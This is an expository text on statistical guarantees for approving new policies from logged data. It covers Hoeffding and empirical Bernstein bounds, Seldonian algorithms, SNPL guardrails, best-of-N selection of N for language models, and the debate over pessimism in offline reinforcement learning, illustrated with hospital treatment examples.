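Sakhi and colleagues also note that their bounds don't cover doubly robust estimators, because the bounds require costs that are never positive (equivalently, rewards that are never negative). Doubly robust estimators start from a model's predicted reward and use the weights only to correct its errors, which can be positive or negative. Shrinking the weights can therefore raise or lower the estimate.

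In the two-action example, the 10,000 records give a much tighter bound than 17.6%. About 100 of them would show action B, with four harms among those. Averaging the exact binomial upper limits on the two actions' rates of harm puts the target policy's rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. This works because there are only two actions and no patient histories to account for.

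## Proofs for lower confidence bounds used to approve a new policy

A hospital can use high-confidence off-policy evaluation to decide from old records whether to replace its treatment rule. It computes a lower confidence bound on the new rule's value and switches only if the bound exceeds a threshold, such as the old rule's recovery rate. If the new rule's true value is below the threshold, the hospital can approve it only when the bound is higher than that true value, which at 95% confidence happens on at most one dataset in twenty. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) made this practical for policies that involve many decisions in a row, where the multiplied importance weights can make textbook bounds useless.

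### Bounds that hold for any amount of data

Let $X_t=w_tR_t$ be a record's importance weight times its reward, and let $b$ be the largest value $X_t$ could take. For $n$ records and confidence level $1-\delta$, Hoeffding's lower bound is the average of the $X_t$ minus $b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 1,000 records and weights up to 50, the 95% margin is about 1.9, so the bound is vacuous for a value between 0 and 1. Clipping the weights at 10 reduces the margin to about 0.39.

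The empirical Bernstein inequality, in Maurer and Pontil's 2009 version, also takes account of how much the records actually vary, through the sample variance $\hat V$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$v(\pi)\ge\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The term containing the range $b$ now shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, but that doesn't help enough when $b$ is very large. Thomas and colleagues tried both bounds on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car must rock its way out of a valley. In 100,000 runs of 20 steps, the largest $X_t$ was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. For a value between 0 and 1, Hoeffding gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 and empirical Bernstein gave −129,703.

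To fix this, Thomas and colleagues capped each $X_t$ at a limit $c$, giving $Y_t=\min(X_t,c)$. As with clipped weights, the mean of $Y_t$ is at most $v(\pi)$. Each $Y_t/c$ lies between 0 and 1, so Maurer and Pontil's inequality applies to it with a range of 1. Multiplying by $c$ gives the formula above with $Y$ in place of $X$ and $c$ in place of $b$, which removes the billion. The lower bound for mountain car rose to 0.154, compared with an average of 0.191. The proof requires a cap that doesn't depend on the records used to compute the bound, so they chose $c$ using one record in twenty and computed the bound from the rest.

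Another way to limit the estimate's range is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This "self-normalised" estimate always lies between 0 and 1, but it is biased, and not always in the safe direction. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) proved a finite-sample lower bound that corrects for the bias. Their proof assumes that exactly one action is right in each situation, which suits classification better than medicine.

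### Bounds that hold only approximately

Two popular methods give tighter bounds by assuming more. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed and subtracts about 1.65 standard errors from it. The bootstrap resamples the existing records with replacement to create thousands of new datasets, then takes roughly the fifth percentile of the resulting estimates. Both become accurate as the data grow, but neither is guaranteed to hold at any particular sample size. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use the term "semi-safe" for algorithms whose guarantee rests on an assumption of this kind, which is sensible but not strictly true.

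An example with 1,000 patients shows how much the assumption helps. The new rule treats 900 of them as the old one did, and 450 of those patients recovered. The other 100 belong to a group in which doctors chose treatment F one time in fifty, while the new rule always chooses it. Two of them received F, and one of those two recovered. That recovery has a weight of 50, so the estimated value is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50.

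| 95% lower bound | Weights up to 50 | Clipped at 10 | Clipped at 1 | Holds at any sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −1.44 | 0.07 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | −0.07 | 0.32 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Student's t | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 | No |
| Bootstrap | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | No |

Clipping the weights at 1 gives the two guaranteed methods their best results here, but it also means the hospital could never show that a new rule beats the old one. If no weight exceeds 1, the estimate can't exceed the average reward in the records.

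The direction of a semi-safe bound's error depends on which values the dataset is likely to miss. Importance-weighted rewards have rare, very large values, and a sample that misses them gives a bound that is too low, which is safe. Thomas and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations at each sample size, using a distribution of this shape. The t-test was too cautious with few records, and its error rate approached the permitted 5% with more. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout, and the capped bound never failed.

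Rare bad outcomes have the opposite effect. Suppose the new rule is identical to the old one, a side effect affects one patient in a thousand, and the hospital wants a lower bound on the share of patients who don't get it. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 records contain no cases. The sample variance is then zero and every bootstrap dataset is the same, so both methods give a lower bound of 100%, even though the true share is 99.9%. Empirical Bernstein gives a correct lower bound of 99.1%.

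Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) write in *Bootstrapping with Models* that the bootstrap can need about a tenth of the data. They cut the requirement further by simulating the new policy in a learned model of the environment. But if the model can't represent the true environment, the estimates converge on a wrong value, and more data only tightens the interval around it.

### An algorithm that may return "No Solution Found"

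A Seldonian algorithm builds the approval test into the learning. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named the idea after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a policy is unacceptable, and the designer of the algorithm has to guarantee

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

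where $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns. The 2015 policy-improvement algorithm is an early example, with $g$ equal to the threshold minus the policy's value. It works like this:

1. Put a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search for one candidate policy using the training set only. For each policy, predict the lower bound it would get on the test set. Among those predicted to pass, take the one with the highest estimated value.
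3. Compute the actual lower bound for that candidate on the test set.
4. If the bound reaches the threshold, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the hospital keeps its old rule.

The candidate depends only on the training set, so it can be treated as a fixed policy when it is evaluated on the test set, and the ordinary bound applies. A bad candidate passes with probability at most $\delta$ however the search found it, so Step 2 can use even a neural network that nobody understands.

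The guarantee gives each bad policy at most a 5% chance of approval, but more than 5% of approved policies may be bad. Suppose 100 hospitals each test one candidate, and 90 of the candidates are worse than the old rule. Up to 4.5 of those 90 may pass on average. If half of the ten good ones pass, nearly half of all approved policies could be bad. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" also satisfies the guarantee.

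Approval can require a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues evaluated an advertising policy in a simulator built from a large company's web traffic. The old policy produced 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086, a 12% improvement. The capped bound was 0.077 with 2 million users' records, just enough for approval, and 0.0803 with 5 million, while Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

In the 2017 work, which adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, a separate constraint on harm worked better than a penalty in the reward. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised such episodes. The Seldonian algorithm required evidence that a policy wouldn't increase these episodes. In 200 trials it never returned a policy that did, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months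 of data.

### Testing many candidates

A valid 95% bound covers one policy, chosen in advance. If a hospital tests 20 rules that are all slightly worse than the threshold, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide $\delta$ by the number of rules (the Bonferroni correction). The Seldonian remedy is to compare the 20 rules on the training set and test only the best one.

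Repeated testing over time causes the same problem. Thomas and colleagues also describe a version of their algorithm that runs again whenever new data arrive, but its guarantee covers each round separately. With $\delta=0.05$, the chance of approving at least one bad policy over ten rounds could be up to 50%. The hospital can divide $\delta$ among the planned rounds, or use a bound that holds simultaneously after every batch, such as Haddouche and Sakhi's.

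### Subtracting one pessimistic estimate from another

Suppose the new rule's lower bound is 0.52 and the old rule's is 0.45. The difference of 0.07 doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the true values could be 0.55 for the new rule and 0.60 for the old one. Both bounds would then be correct, but switching would lose five recoveries per hundred patients. Underestimating the old rule is therefore an unsafe error, because it makes the new rule look better by comparison.

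In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) have a search engine deploy a new ranking policy only when its lower confidence bound exceeds the old policy's upper bound. A worse policy can pass only if at least one of the two bounds fails. If each fails with probability at most $\delta$, the probability of a wrong approval in any one test is at most $2\delta$. Using $\delta/2$ for each bound reduces this to $\delta$.

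Bounding the improvement directly is usually better. If the old rule produced the records, each record contributes $(w_t-1)R_t$, which is zero when the two rules agree. Suppose the rules differ for a tenth of patients, for whom doctors tossed a coin between a treatment that works 80% of the time and one that works 40% of the time. The new rule always picks the better treatment. Half of the other patients recover, so the true values are 0.53 for the new rule and 0.51 for the old one. If 10,000 records match the expected frequencies, separate empirical Bernstein bounds put the new rule above 0.511 and the old one below 0.526, so the new rule fails the test. Applying the same inequality to the difference gives a lower bound of 0.012 on the improvement, so the new rule passes.

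### Choosing and testing on the same records

A learner that searches millions of policies and computes a bound from the same records it used for the search has in effect run millions of tests. A Bonferroni correction can't fix this when the number of possible policies is infinite. Jagerman and colleagues' algorithm has this problem because it updates the new policy with every logged record and then computes the bounds from the same log. Their proof assumes a policy fixed in advance. Thomas and colleagues recommend reusing test records in later rounds. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover this, but expect the bounds to be conservative enough to outweigh the error.

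Holding out a test set solves the problem but uses up data, which matters most when effects are small and there are many requirements. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that want to improve one goal metric without damaging several "guardrail" metrics. A policy is acceptable if each guardrail stays above a set fraction of its baseline value, and the probability of returning a policy that breaks any guardrail must be at most $\alpha$.

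Safe noisy policy learning (SNPL) uses all the records both to choose a policy and to test it. For each policy, it computes a lower bound on the change in every guardrail, takes the lowest bound, and adds random noise to it. It also adds noise to the pass mark of zero. The first few policies whose noisy bounds clear the noisy pass mark go on a shortlist. SNPL then recomputes the bounds for the shortlist without noise, at a stricter error level, and returns the policy with the best estimated goal metric among those that pass. If none passes, it returns the baseline.

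The noise makes the shortlist insensitive to any one record. Formally, changing a single record multiplies the probability of any particular shortlist by at most $e^\varepsilon$, a condition borrowed from differential privacy. A shortlist that barely depends on individual records can't exploit their accidents very much, and the correction is explicit. For any $\delta$ between 0 and $\alpha$, the final bounds must use the level

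$$\alpha'=(\alpha-\delta)\exp\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}\Big).$$

With the experiment's settings, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1/\sqrt n$, the best choice of $\delta$ gives $\alpha'\approx0.081$. So reusing the whole dataset reduces the permitted error by about two percentage points.

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on a randomised trial of text messages, with 2,949 candidate policies. An acceptable policy could not reduce user retention, and it could raise message costs by at most half. They drew datasets of different sizes from about 13,000 records. With 12,000 records and finite-sample bounds, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of runs, while data splitting and Bonferroni did so in at most 34%. None of these methods approved a bad policy.

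SNPL's advantage over Bonferroni depends on weak signals. In a synthetic test with larger effects and 500 candidates, SNPL returned a new policy in 19% of runs and Bonferroni in 63%. Approximate bounds did badly on small samples. With 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the policies approved by one data-splitting variant broke a guardrail.

### How many answers a language model should draw

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same ideas to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model draws $N$ answers to a prompt and a separate scoring model picks the one to use. A larger $N$ gives more good answers to choose from, but also more bad answers that the scorer overrates. The old policy is to draw one answer, the new policy is to draw $N$ and use the one the scorer rates highest, and the question is which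 $N$ to use.

Importance weights normally require the probability of each logged answer, which many companies don't reveal, but here the answer's rank by score is enough. Leaving ties aside, if a fraction $F$ of the model's answers to a prompt score lower than the logged answer, that answer outscores $N-1$ others with probability $F^{N-1}$, and its weight is $NF^{N-1}$. At $N=256$, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 20, and a mid-ranked answer has a weight near zero.

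The "no-harm" rule directly estimates the improvement over $N=1$ for $N=2,4,8,\ldots,256$. It uses a bootstrap that accounts for the shared data to compute lower bounds that hold simultaneously for all eight improvements. It then picks the $N$ with the highest lower bound, or $N=1$ if no bound is positive. This rule avoids the mistakes of uncorrected testing and of subtracting two lower bounds. Because the bounds hold simultaneously, it can also choose and test $N$ on the same records, provided the scorer and any reward model come from separate data.

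The theorem guarantees that the chosen $N$ does at least as well as $N=1$ with probability at least $1-\alpha-o(1)$, where $o(1)$ is an error that shrinks to zero as the number of records grows. It doesn't give the size of this error for any actual dataset. Hoeffding's inequality would avoid the unknown term, but with weights up to 256 and 3,973 records, its margin is about 5.

Schweisthal and colleagues tested the rule on school mathematics problems with Qwen3.5-4B, using 3,973 logged prompts, $\alpha=0.05$ and 100 repetitions. They used both plain importance weighting and a doubly robust estimator, and measured the results on separate test questions. With a weak scorer, drawing more answers never helped on average, so the right choice was $N=1$. With a strong scorer, always drawing 256 answers raised accuracy by 3.11 percentage points.

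| Estimator and rule | Runs that did harm, weak scorer | Average change, weak scorer | Average gain, strong scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights, highest estimate | 77% | −0.84 points | 2.57 points |
| Plain weights, no-harm rule | 1% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Doubly robust, highest estimate | 73% | −0.82 | 2.91 |
| Doubly robust, no-harm rule | 14% | −0.19 | 2.23 |

The no-harm rule prevented most of the harm, but its 14% harm rate is well above the nominal 5%. This is probably because the weights at $N=256$ leave an effective sample of only about 25 prompts, too few for the large-sample approximation. In this setting, the doubly robust estimator's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. Plain weights kept the harm rate down, but with the strong scorer they lost almost nine-tenths of the available gain.

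### What no lower bound covers

All these proofs assume that future cases come from the same source as the records. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when conditions change, and *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) treats changing conditions as a separate problem from high-confidence evaluation. A bound on the new rule's improvement over the old one is less vulnerable to such changes than a bound on the new rule's value, because a change that affects both rules equally cancels out. But a bound on the improvement gives no protection if a new strain of a disease resists only the treatment that the new rule recommends.

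The logged probabilities also have to be right. As in an earlier example, if the log records half the true probability that doctors gave a treatment, the estimated value of always giving it can nearly double. If this error lifts a bad rule's estimate above the threshold, more data make the rule more likely to be approved, because they shrink the margin without reducing the error.

Finally, the bound covers only what someone chose to record. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. A limit on low blood sugar doesn't protect against a complication that nobody measured. An average can also hide a recorded harm. A rule that saves ten more patients in one group and loses five more in another passes a test on total recoveries. The hospital can add a guardrail for each group, but it has to know which groups to check.

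## Proofs for pessimistic planning from fixed data, and the dispute over its optimality

A hospital can use lower bounds to choose among policies as well as to approve one. It computes a lower bound on each candidate's value and picks the candidate with the highest bound. That bound still gives a minimum for the chosen policy's value, but the hospital also wants to know how much better another choice could have been.

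### Why the highest lower bound is a good choice

Suppose an estimate $L(\pi)$ is at most the true value $v(\pi)$ for every candidate at once. Let $\hat\pi$ be the candidate with the highest $L$, and let $\pi'$ be any rival. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, split the rival's advantage like this:

$$v(\pi')-v(\hat\pi)=\big[v(\pi')-L(\pi')\big]+\big[L(\pi')-L(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[L(\hat\pi)-v(\hat\pi)\big].$$

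The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. The last bracket can't be positive either, because $L$ never exceeds the truth. That leaves

$$v(\pi')-v(\hat\pi)\le v(\pi')-L(\pi').$$

The hospital therefore loses to any rival by at most the amount by which it underestimated that rival.

Usually $L$ is an ordinary estimate minus a margin $b(\pi)$ that covers its error, so the underestimate is at most $2b(\pi')$. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call this inequality folklore because they could not find its original source. Buckman and colleagues proved a more flexible form, in which the regret is at most the smallest value of $v(\pi^*)-v(\pi)+2b(\pi)$ over all candidate policies $\pi$. One good policy with a small margin is therefore enough to give a useful limit. For example, if the best policy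 is worth 0.80 with a margin of 0.30, it only limits the regret to 2 × 0.30 = 0.60, which is useless. But a policy worth 0.75 with a margin of 0.02 limits the regret to 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09.

A greedy learner picks the policy with the highest unbiased estimate $\hat v$. With $\hat v$ in place of $L$, the last bracket becomes $\hat v(\hat\pi)-v(\hat\pi)$, the overestimate of the chosen policy's value, which tends to be positive because of the optimizer's curse. To limit this overestimate, the learner needs accurate estimates for every policy it might pick.

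*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where more data never helps the greedy learner. All but one of the records come from an option with a mean reward of 1, and the last comes from an option with a mean of 0. Each reward has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The single record exceeds the good option's average about 16% of the time, however many records the good option has, so the greedy learner loses about 0.16 on average. A learner that uses a lower confidence bound almost never makes this mistake.

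Chen and colleagues measure coverage of a single policy with the single-policy concentrability coefficient $C^*$. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often the best policy would produce them and how often they occur in the data. With only one decision and one kind of patient, $C^*$ is 1 divided by the best option's share of the records. For $N$ records and $A$ options, with the same noise as in the example, the pessimistic choice has regret of at most

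$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^*\ln(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, once $N$ is at least $8C^*\ln(2/\delta)$. It makes no difference how rarely doctors used the other options.

The greedy learner's requirement is much harder to meet when decisions are sequential. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. With two actions at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million paths, so some path gets less than a millionth of the data under any behaviour policy. The corresponding coefficient for all policies is then over a million, while for a single path that doctors often followed it might be 2 or 3.

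### Passing a lower bound from step to step

With several steps, the value of an action depends on what happens afterwards, and the hospital has to estimate that from the same records. The pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues works backwards from the last step. Let there be $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and let $\hat V_{h+1}(s)$ be the estimated value of reaching state $s$ at step $h+1$. The Bellman backup

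$$(\mathcal B_h V)(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r_h+V(s_{h+1})\mid s_h=s,\,a_h=a\big]$$

adds the immediate reward to the value of the next state. The hospital doesn't know these averages, so it computes an estimate $\hat{\mathcal B}_h$ from the records and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=(\hat{\mathcal B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-\Gamma_h(s,a),\qquad \hat V_h(s)=\max_a\hat Q_h(s,a).$$

It clips $\hat Q_h$ to between zero and $H-h+1$, the most reward the remaining steps could give. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ at each step. With a stated probability, the penalty must be at least as large as the error of the estimated backup for all states, actions and steps at once.

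Suppose each patient makes two visits and only the final outcome counts. At the first visit, doctors choose a drug or surgery. Of the patients who started on the drug, 900 received it again and 70% of them recovered, while ten were switched to injections and nine recovered. Five patients had physiotherapy after surgery, and all recovered. Hoeffding penalties that hold for all three second-visit treatments at once with 95% probability are 0.05, 0.49 and 0.69. Subtracting them from the observed recovery rates gives lower bounds of 0.65 for repeating the drug, 0.41 for injections and 0.31 for physiotherapy. The lower bound for each first treatment is the highest bound among the treatments that follow it, which is 0.65 for the drug and 0.31 for surgery. A pessimistic hospital therefore gives the drug at both visits. A greedy planner, relying on the observed rates alone, would have chosen surgery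 and expected every patient to recover.

The proof that $\hat V$ stays below the learned policy's true value $V^{\hat\pi}$ goes by induction. After the last step both are zero. Now suppose $\hat V_{h+1}\le V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}$ in every state. Then

$$\hat Q_h\le\mathcal B_h\hat V_{h+1}\le\mathcal B_hV^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}=Q^{\hat\pi}_h.$$

The first inequality holds because the penalty covers the estimation error. It still holds when a negative value is raised to zero, since true values are never negative. The second holds because lowering the value of the next states can only lower their average. Substituting the action that $\hat\pi$ takes gives $\hat V_h\le V^{\hat\pi}_h$, and the same argument then applies to the previous step. For problems with no last step to start from, *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) shows that one backup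 under the learned policy never lowers the estimate, and then repeats the backup until the estimate converges to the true value.

The regret bound needs the other side of the error as well. Since the estimated backup is at most $\Gamma_h$ too low before the hospital subtracts $\Gamma_h$, the estimate $\hat Q_h$ is at most $2\Gamma_h$ below $\mathcal B_h\hat V_{h+1}$. Following the best policy $\pi^*$ for one step therefore adds at most $2\Gamma_h$ to the gap between its true value and $\hat V$. Adding up the steps gives

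$$V_1^{\pi^*}(s)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s)\le2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\mid s_1=s\big].$$

The average is over the path that the best policy would take, so penalties elsewhere don't affect the bound. The learned policy can therefore be much better than the doctors were if they usually chose badly but followed the best course often enough to measure it.

Jin and colleagues let the doctors choose actions in almost any way, including by learning from earlier patients. But each recorded reward and next state must depend only on the recorded state and action. A doctor breaks this assumption by choosing surgery for patients who look strong without recording that they look strong.

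Another, subtler problem is that the hospital computes $\hat V_{h+1}$ from the same records it then uses to estimate that function's average. Jin and colleagues deal with this by making the penalty large enough for every function that $\hat V_{h+1}$ could have been. Alternatively, the hospital can divide the records into $H$ groups and use a fresh group for each step. This allows a smaller penalty for a given amount of data but leaves each step with less data.

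### What "minimax optimal" means for pessimistic value iteration

A method is minimax optimal if no other method has a better worst case, usually up to a constant or a slowly growing factor. Whether a method is optimal in this sense depends on which problems the worst case covers and how one measures the loss.

Jin and colleagues prove their result for problems in which $d$ known features, collected in a vector $\phi(s,a)$, determine the mean rewards and transition probabilities linearly. Their penalty is

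$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\Lambda_h$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the records at step $h$, plus the identity matrix. If every state and action has its own feature, this is simply $\beta/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}$, where $N_h(s,a)$ counts the matching records.

Let $D$ be the sum of these square roots, without $\beta$, averaged over the best policy's path. Pessimistic value iteration has regret of at most $2\beta D$. Jin and colleagues also show that for any algorithm there is a problem and a dataset on which the expected ratio of regret to $D$ is at least some constant. So pessimistic value iteration's worst-case ratio is the best possible up to the factor $\beta$, which is proportional to $dH$ and also contains a logarithm. With $d = 100$ features and $H = 10$ steps, $dH$ is 1,000.

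Their theorem supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that no other policy can do better given the dataset. It concerns the worst case, and it divides the regret by $D$, which is large when the data hardly cover the best policy, so a large loss counts for little in that case. Li and colleagues add that the lower bound is too weak by a factor of $\sqrt d$, because its proof compares only two hypotheses.

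### One worst case for the whole problem

Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a separate penalty for each state and action. The resulting estimate can be lower than the policy's value in every world that fits the data, because the worst cases for different states may contradict each other.

For example, suppose a new treatment's success rate changes linearly with age. Nearly all the records come from middle-aged patients, half of whom recovered. The data allow the rate for young patients to be anywhere from 30% to 70%, with the rate for old patients equally far from 50% in the other direction. Future patients will be half young and half old, so the treatment will work for 50% of them whatever the slope is. But the lower bound for each group, computed separately, is 30%. If an established treatment works for 40% of patients at every age, a hospital that relies on these separate bounds will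 keep it, even though the new treatment would produce ten more recoveries per hundred patients at any slope the data allow.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by taking one worst case for the whole problem, over a list of candidate Q-functions. With $\mathcal F_\pi$ as the set of candidates that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation for policy $\pi$ on the data, they choose

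$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi}f(s_0,\pi),$$

where $f(s_0,\pi)$ is the value that $f$ gives to following $\pi$ from the starting state $s_0$. In the age example, each $f$ has a single slope, so the new treatment gets its correct value of 50%.

To test whether $f$ satisfies the equation, Xie and colleagues first compute the squared error between $f(s,a)$ and a target, which is the recorded reward plus $f$'s value for the recorded next state. Because the next state is random, even the true Q-function has some squared error. They therefore subtract the smallest squared error that any function on the list can achieve against the same targets, which removes most of the noise.

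If the true Q-function of every policy survives the test, the earlier regret argument applies. It remains to limit the underestimate of the rival. When there is no fixed last step, researchers usually discount later rewards, and a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon $T$ of 100 steps. In terms of $T$, the error of any $f$ is exactly

$$f(s_0,\pi)-v(\pi)=T\;\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[f-\mathcal B^{\pi}f\big],$$

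where $\mathcal B^\pi f$ is the reward plus the discounted value that $f$ gives to the next state, and the average runs over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits. The test keeps $f-\mathcal B^\pi f$ small on the data. If the data cover the rival, it is also small on the rival's path. Jiang and Xie's version gives a regret proportional to $\sqrt{C_{\pi'}/n}$, where $C_{\pi'}$ measures the coverage of the rival alone. The corresponding bound for a greedy learner contains the largest coefficient of any policy.

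In linear problems with few actions, Xie and colleagues' method needs about $d$ times fewer records than Jin and colleagues' method. But the separate penalties have an advantage. Li and colleagues point out that a rule that is pessimistic in every state has a guarantee for any mix of future patients. If only old patients turn up, the new treatment's 50% may fall to 30%, which the separate bounds already allow for.

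The amount of data needed also depends on the shape of the set of possible worlds. Li and colleagues compare a family of such sets in linear problems with one decision. Bellman-consistent pessimism uses a set shaped like a ball, and they recommend one shaped like a cube. On their hardest examples, the ball can require about $d$ times as many records as the cube. But rotating the features can weaken the cube's advantage, because it depends on the choice of coordinates. Nobody has shown that one form of pessimism is best for all problems.

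Bellman-consistent pessimism is hard to use in practice because it has to search all policies and find the worst Q-function for each. Efficient algorithms exist for linear problems. Jiang and Xie report that with neural networks, the nested search is hard to tune and practical versions resort to updates that the proof doesn't cover.

### When optimism has the same worst case

Xiao and colleagues questioned whether these theorems show that pessimism is better than the alternatives. They studied the simplest setting, a choice among $k$ options with $n_i$ records on option $i$. Each rule picks the option with the highest

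$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the observed average. A negative $\alpha$ gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an upper confidence bound, which favours options with few records. With fixed data, such optimism looks reckless.

They fix the numbers of records and take the worst case over the options' true mean rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Let $n_{\min}$ be the number of records on the least-sampled option. No rule can guarantee an average loss below a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. Every rule with $\alpha$ between $-\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ and $+\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$, for a suitable $\delta$, has a loss of at most

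$$12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}.$$

Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are therefore all minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors.

The reason is that the least-sampled option could be better or worse than it looks, so a rule that favors it and a rule that avoids it can each be wrong in the worst case. The example from Chen and colleagues shows this if we consider it both as given and with the two options' means swapped. One option has a single record and the other has very many. The table gives the average loss with $\alpha=\pm2.72$, the value for two options at $\delta=0.05$.

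| Rule | Rarely tried option is worse by 1 | Rarely tried option is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Greedy | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Optimistic | 0.96 | 0.00 |

With $n\ge5$ records on the rare option, the greedy rule's worst average loss here is about $0.17/\sqrt n$, compared with about $1.5/\sqrt n$ for the other two rules. All three are equally good by the theorem's standard, which ignores constants and logarithms.

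They next prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. They divide a rule's loss on each problem by the smallest loss that any nearly minimax rule achieves on it. For every rule, the largest ratio across problems grows without limit as the data increase. The proof uses two mirror-image problems, one where the first option is better and one where the second is. A rule that leans slightly towards the first option does very well on the first problem, and its mirror image does very well on the second, but no single rule can match both.

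The ratio makes the difference look large because it compares very small losses. With 100 records on each option and means of 1 and 0, the greedy rule loses less than one part in a trillion on average. A rule that favors the better option might lose 200 times less, but the difference would be too small for a hospital to notice. Under the theorem, no rule can meet a mathematical definition of "best on every problem," but this doesn't show that the choice of rule matters much on those two problems.

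The choice between pessimism and optimism matters a great deal when the only options doctors tried often were bad ones. Suppose they gave each of nine old treatments to 2,000 patients, with a 30% success rate, and gave only four patients a new treatment that actually works 80% of the time. With Hoeffding margins that cover all ten treatments, the old ones have lower bounds of about 0.26, while the new one's can't exceed 0.19, even if all four patients recovered. The pessimist therefore keeps an old treatment and gives up 50 recoveries per 100 patients. The optimist is certain to choose the new treatment, but would do so even if all four patients had died.

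### The case for pessimism

Xiao and colleagues also give two arguments in favour of pessimism. The first concerns how often each rule has favourable data. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which option $i$ falls short of the best. Ignoring a small term $\delta$, the pessimist's loss is at most

$$\Delta_i+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(k/\delta)}{n_i}}$$

for any option $i$. The optimist's bound has the same form, but its square root uses the least-sampled option among all those worse than $i$. So the pessimist needs plenty of data on one good option, while the optimist needs it on all the options that are worse than a good one. The greedy rule's bound is small only when both conditions hold.

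Suppose $m$ of the $k$ options have unlimited data, the rest have one record each, and every set of $m$ options is equally likely to be the well-sampled one. The pessimist's bound is then lower than the optimist's with probability at least $1-1/\binom km$, because the only exception is when the well-sampled options are exactly the $m$ worst. This minimum probability is 50% for two options with one well sampled, and 99.6% for ten options with five well sampled.

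These figures compare guarantees, and actual losses may differ less. With ten options, the pessimist picks the best of the five well-sampled ones, which ranks about second on average. The optimist's guarantee only matches an option ranked about ninth on average, but in practice the optimist would pick almost at random among the five barely tried options, with an average rank between fifth and sixth. That is still clearly worse than the pessimist's choice. Simulations by Xiao and colleagues with up to 100 options also favoured pessimism more as the number of options grew.

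The well-sampled options in real records aren't random, because doctors mostly use treatments they believe in. This helps a pessimistic planner if the doctors are usually right. The exceptional case arises when a field has used the wrong treatments for decades, and a hospital can't tell from the records alone which situation it is in. According to Steier, the method's drawback is that it avoids poorly covered actions even when their true value is high.

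The other argument, from Xiao and colleagues, changes the measure of success by dividing each rule's loss by the difficulty of predicting the best option's value when that option is already known. Under this weighted criterion, the pessimistic rule's worst ratio is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the total number of records. For the greedy and optimistic rules, the ratio grows without limit on some sequences of datasets, even after it is divided by $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

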